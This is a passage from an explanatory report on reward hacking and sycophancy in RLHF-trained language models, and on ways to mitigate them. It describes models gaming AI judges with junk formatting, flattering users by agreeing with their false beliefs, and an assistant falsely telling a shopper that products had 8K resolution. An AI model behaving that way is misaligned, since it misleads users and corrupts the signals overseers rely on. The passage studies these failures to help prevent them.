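Without a KL penalty, training against the judge produced answers full of surplus brackets and HTML tags, which earned high marks although the mathematics was wrong. The penalty prevented this. It had little effect on this model when a program checked the answers, but it lowered a smaller model's accuracy from 52% to 44%. Some developers have therefore dropped the penalty for tasks with automatically checked rewards.

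A KL penalty restrains useful changes along with harmful ones. In the earlier example with a reward gap of 0.3, strengthening the penalty by reducing β from 10 to 5 lowers agreement with a user's error from 93% to 75%, but it also weakens every improvement that the ratings correctly reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far a policy can follow a flawed reward but doesn't repair the reward.

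The penalty can fail if a reward model makes rare but enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that some policies can then get unlimited reward while being no more useful than the base policy. Suppose one answer in a trillion mistakenly gets a reward of a million. A policy that gives such answers 0.1% of the time, and otherwise copies the base policy, gains about 1,000 in average reward. Its KL divergence is at most 0.001 × log(10¹²) ≈ 0.03, so the penalty is negligible. If errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an error of a million would be so improbable that the same strategy would produce a divergence of about 500 million. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to be safer in this way, so their result is mainly a warning about other sources of reward.

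Distance from the base policy is also an imperfect measure of danger. In a summarisation experiment, Ackermann and colleagues periodically reset the reference point for the KL penalty to the current policy, which let the model move further from its starting point during training. The win rate of a model with 1 billion parameters rose from 62% to 78%, as judged by a larger reward model used as the ground truth. Weakening the penalty instead did not work as well. For the strongest model tested, however, resetting the reference point made no real difference.

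Their explanation is that tricks often occupy narrow peaks in the reward. Adding one HTML tag, for example, barely changes an answer's quality but may greatly change its mark. Gradient regularisation steers training away from such peaks by subtracting a second term from the average reward J:

maximise J − γ · ‖∇J‖²

The gradient ∇J describes how steeply the average reward changes as the model's parameters change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The method did better than a KL penalty in most of the tests, but the largest policy had only 3 billion parameters. Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could also favour a broad region where the reward is wrong. Raters' general liking for agreement may create such a region, since many agreeable answers would score slightly too high.

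Developers can also stop training early, but they need to know when. In the GSM8K experiment, the judge's marks kept rising after true accuracy had peaked. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that stopping when the reward levels off may be too late, because quality can start to fall before then. A sound stopping rule needs evidence of quality from a measure that training has not optimised. Early stopping can then preserve the best version reached so far, but it does not improve the training signal.

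### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, an answer that one scores too highly may not get an inflated score from the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested groups of reward models, known as ensembles, using a larger model in place of human raters. One method used the lowest score in the group, and another lowered the average score when the models' scores differed. Both methods prevented overoptimisation in best-of-N and reduced it in PPO, where preventing it completely also required a small KL penalty.

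Results with human comparisons were less encouraging. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models that differed only in the random choices made during training. Some models differed from the start, while others shared a first training run and differed only in the later stage, when they learned from ratings. All were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons, but they disagreed more about the answers that optimisation produced, especially when their first training runs differed.

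That diversity made ensembles more useful. In best-of-N on a summarisation task, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time on average. Summaries chosen by an ensemble won 87.3% of the time when its members shared a first training run and 90% when they did not.

Even in the more diverse ensembles, the reward models shared some weaknesses. In one test, they learned from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, where about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After a policy was trained against the ensemble, about half of its answers were lists. An audit of the ratings would have found no obvious preference for lists, yet all the reward models had learned to score them highly. Summaries also doubled in length when training rewarded their general quality, and became shorter and less specific when it rewarded factual consistency.

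Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why adding more models brings limited benefits. If J judges each have an error variance of σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

Averaging five judges with independent errors cuts the error variance to 0.2σ². If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.6σ², and adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.5σ². In one of the paper's tests, a panel of four reward models was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

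Disagreement between judges does not reveal the errors they share. Suppose every judge scores flattering answers 2 points too high. Their scores would be the same if flattering answers really were 2 points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone cannot distinguish these cases, so a developer needs an outside check.

They also tested five reward models on mathematics problems, using them to choose among 32 answers from a weak model. Together, the five selected a correct answer for 10% of the test problems, about 3 percentage points more than a single reward model did on average. More than a third of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. More complex ways of combining the scores did not clearly improve on a simple average. Ensembles therefore seem worth using where the extra computation is practical, but they mostly correct chance errors from training and do not remove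 the preferences that raters share.

### Caps on harm

When training adds several rewards together, a large gain on one can pay for a loss on another. Meta's models trained on heart reactions, for example, had slightly more safety violations than the baseline, although safety had a weight in the total. Safe RLHF replaces this trade with a cap. As *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes it, the developer trains a reward model r on judgements of helpfulness and a cost model c on judgements of harm. In the notation used so far, the policy must

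maximise E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ

A model can no longer make up for exceeding the limit τ on average harm by pleasing raters. To enforce the limit during training, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) subtracts a penalty proportional to max(0, E[c] − τ), which is zero while average harm, E[c], stays within the limit.

Both methods limit average harm, so they can permit severe harm to a few people. If a model does serious harm in 2% of conversations, each with a harm score of 1, and none in the rest, its average score is 0.02. That would satisfy a cap of 0.05 even if all the harm fell on the same vulnerable users, as it did in the experiment with simulated therapy conversations.

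A chance constraint instead limits how often safety may drop sharply. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) applies one at every training step, measuring safety against a reference model. Across three models and three tasks with harmful examples in the training data, the method had the lowest or nearly the lowest harm of those compared in almost every case, though it reduced accuracy modestly. But the constraint uses a fixed set of safety examples, so it may miss new kinds of harm that appear as the policy changes.

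Simple rules can work well when a developer knows what to forbid. A filter that rejected farewells in the middle of a conversation would have stopped Meta's models from answering a user's greeting with "bye". It would not have prevented the change in tone that probably earned most of the extra hearts, because warmth is sometimes appropriate and no simple rule identifies when.

### A penalty on agreement

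Shapira and colleagues designed a correction aimed only at sycophancy. It requires that training make the policy no more likely to agree with a user's false belief than the base policy was. Of all the policies that meet this condition, they choose the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce. To obtain it, the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

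λ* = max(0, (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀))

Here m₁ is the base policy's average of exp(βr) over agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over corrections. Ordinary training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. Subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer multiplies m₁ by exp(−βλ), so setting λ to (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀) leaves the odds unchanged. If training would already make agreement rarer, the penalty is zero.

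When every agreeing answer scores 0.3 higher than every correction, m₁/m₀ = exp(0.3β), and

λ* = (1/β) · 0.3β = 0.3

When scores are even, the penalty exactly cancels the gap whatever the optimisation pressure, β, but when they are uneven, the penalty needed depends on β. In the earlier example, corrections scored 1, most agreeing answers scored 0 and a charming 5% scored 3. No penalty is needed there at β = 1, but the penalty is 0.53 at β = 2 and 1.70 at β = 10, because stronger optimisation concentrates on the charming answers. A developer who increases the pressure would have to recalculate the penalty.

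The correction stops training from adding sycophancy but does not remove the sycophancy a model already had. If the base policy agrees with 40% of errors, the corrected policy does too. This matters because Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in three open models was there before preference training.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues propose a single penalty that keeps average agreement across all prompts with false beliefs from rising. Like an average benchmark score, this average can hide large increases on some prompts. In the earlier example, where agreement rose sharply on about a third of prompts but the overall rate stayed at 40%, the single penalty would be almost zero.

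The greatest practical difficulty is detecting when a user's belief is false and an answer endorses it, even if only by tactfully leaving it uncorrected. Shapira and colleagues suggest using an AI judge, a small trained classifier or a probe of the model's internal activity, and warn that training may exploit the detector's mistakes. If a detector misses one in five agreeing answers, the reward gap is 0.3 and β is 10, the penalty reduces agreement only from 93% to 76%, because training shifts the model towards agreeing answers that the detector misses. The detector would then flag only 13% of answers as agreeing.

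The paper proves that the penalty is the smallest correction that works, but does not test it on a trained model. It cites an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. That result supports the general approach, but it remains untested whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

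### Ratings after the consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that feedback at the end of a conversation rewards a model for raising people's expectations. A customer, for example, may be happy with a shop assistant's advice on which television to buy until it arrives. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the rater a likely outcome before asking for a rating.

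Liang and colleagues tested the method on AI assistants for shopping, choosing restaurants and choosing courses. In the shopping task, the assistant knew the details of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, decided what to buy and compared pairs of conversations. In the ordinary version, it compared the conversations straight after deciding. In the hindsight version, it was first told whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. They then trained smaller Llama models on about 10,000 of these comparisons for each task.

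As the assistant trained on immediate feedback, simulated satisfaction rose while the real value of the customers' choices fell. In one example, this assistant told a customer who wanted 8K resolution that two products had it, when neither did. The assistant trained with hindsight said that none of the products offered it.

The researchers then recruited 200 people through Prolific to try the shopping assistants. Each participant used one of the two models in one of ten scenarios. They rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could also return the product, which the researchers counted as regret. The value of a choice was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for buying a suitable one, with higher values for prices closer to that of the cheapest suitable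 option.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two models earned almost the same ratings before people knew the outcome, so a release test based on immediate satisfaction would not have revealed any problem with the first. The gaps in the other three measures are much too large to be due to chance. The study is unusually direct evidence that changing when people give ratings can change what a model learns. However, an AI model produced the ratings used in training, and participants chose among prepared questions and answers.

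An imperfect simulation can still help. Liang and colleagues keep the assistant's sales talk out of the information used to predict the outcome, so the assistant gains nothing by describing a product too favourably. But a bad simulation could still teach the assistant to give bad advice. For example, if every risky decision turned out well in the simulation, hindsight ratings would reward reckless advice.

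Shopping also suits the method because a product either has the feature or lacks it, and the customer soon finds out. Advice about a marriage may take years to show its effects, and no one may ever learn what would have happened otherwise. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that more complicated chains of events would need other kinds of simulation. Hindsight also cannot settle which preferences should count when the system has changed someone's tastes.

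### Help for raters

Developers could also help raters spot mistakes before judging an answer. An AI model might write a critique of the answer, or the developer might split one large judgement into smaller ones. For instance, a program could check whether a quotation appears in the source, leaving the rater to decide only whether a real quotation supports the argument. This check would have exposed much of the invented evidence that fooled raters in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

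Help for raters is limited by what the helper knows. In the 2026 experiment on expressions of doubt, warnings clearly reduced people's acceptance of wrong statements only when experimenters who knew the truth had placed the warnings. An assistant that misses the same errors as the policy may leave raters more confident in those errors.

Dividing a judgement into parts does not guarantee better verdicts. In *JudgmentBench*, attorneys came closer to the intended order when they compared two documents than when they scored documents against a detailed rubric. Division seems most promising when someone can check each part independently, such as whether a quotation is real.

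These experiments measured people's judgements, but not how training on those judgements would change a model's errors. If an assistant helps raters catch half of a model's errors, training on their ratings will reward the errors they miss more than the ones they catch. A convincing test would therefore train a model on assisted ratings and then have experts look for mistakes in its answers without the assistant.

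### Written principles and AI judges

Written principles can take precedence over raters' tastes. A principle that an assistant should correct false claims applies even where most people would enjoy being agreed with. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for feedback based on explicit rules or AI oversight. An AI judge can also apply the same rules to millions of answers without tiring or taking offence.

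However, the rules can bring the problem back, as they did in a 2026 Meta experiment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values likely to favour sycophancy from 3,602 seen in real conversations between people and AI models. Claude Opus wrote the judge's rubrics from instructions that did not mention sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". The one for social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

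After 1,000 training steps, the versions of Llama 3.2 3B trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases, compared with 36.93% for those trained to suppress it. The rate was higher with emphasis for all 20 values, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 percentage points. With a neutral rubric the rate was 37.89%, so emphasising a value had about twice as large an effect as suppressing it.

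The experiment shows that well-meant criteria can reward flattery, but its figures do not measure how much sycophancy AI judges usually cause, because the researchers picked the values to provoke it. A developer can at least read a rubric and delete the line about contentious corrections, which is easier than finding the same preference in a million ratings.

AI judges also make mistakes that have nothing to do with their rubrics. In the GSM8K experiment, the judge had the correct answer and still gave high marks to nonsense with unusual formatting. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that judges working from instructions alone were easy to exploit when their verdicts on mathematics answers served as the reward. The answers that fooled them were ordinary wrong solutions, which a filter for unusual formatting would not catch. Replacing people with an AI judge is therefore safest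 where the judge's verdicts can be checked against known answers during training.

### Tests before and after release

None of these corrections is reliable enough to make testing unnecessary. A common test for sycophancy is to ask the model the same question with and without a hint of the user's mistaken belief, and check whether the hint changes the answer.

A good test must also separate flattery from justified agreement, as SycoDrift does. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used this set of messages to study personalisation in 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. Without a user profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% for the best model to 47.88% for the worst.

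The models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of those who seemed open to it. A test made up of polite, curious questions could therefore make a model look much safer than it is. The messages were written to invite agreement, so the high rates do not describe ordinary use.

The AI model that grades the responses disagreed with people's judgements in about 7% to 8% of validation cases, which is more than the 3-point effect of the rubrics. Many of its errors should cancel out when it compares two similar models on the same messages, so the test is better at detecting differences than at establishing an exact rate. The test also can't reliably show which kind of pressure causes the failure. Each message was meant to use one tactic, such as flattery or an appeal to authority, but two independent AI judges agreed that the intended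 tactic was the main one in only 23.3% of a sample.

A test has a more serious weakness when it comes from the same ratings as the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their trained policies with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, and with PaLM 2, a Google model that had not been trained on them. PaLM 2 detected more cases in which further training made answers worse. The larger reward model probably shared some of the errors that training was exploiting. OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update had a similar flaw.

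Ratings from new people are more independent, but new raters have the same limits of human attention. They would not notice a convincing false quotation, a hidden software error or advice that goes wrong a month later. Catching those requires evidence from outside the ratings, such as questions with known answers, checks by experts who have enough time, records of what an agent did, or follow-up with users after the consequences are clear.

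Tests after release also have to be large or well targeted. At the earlier example's rate of one harmful conversation in 2,500, a developer would need to examine about 7,500 random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The developer would find such cases sooner by concentrating on conversations where users seem dependent, angry or certain of a false belief, provided it has guessed correctly which users the model treats differently.
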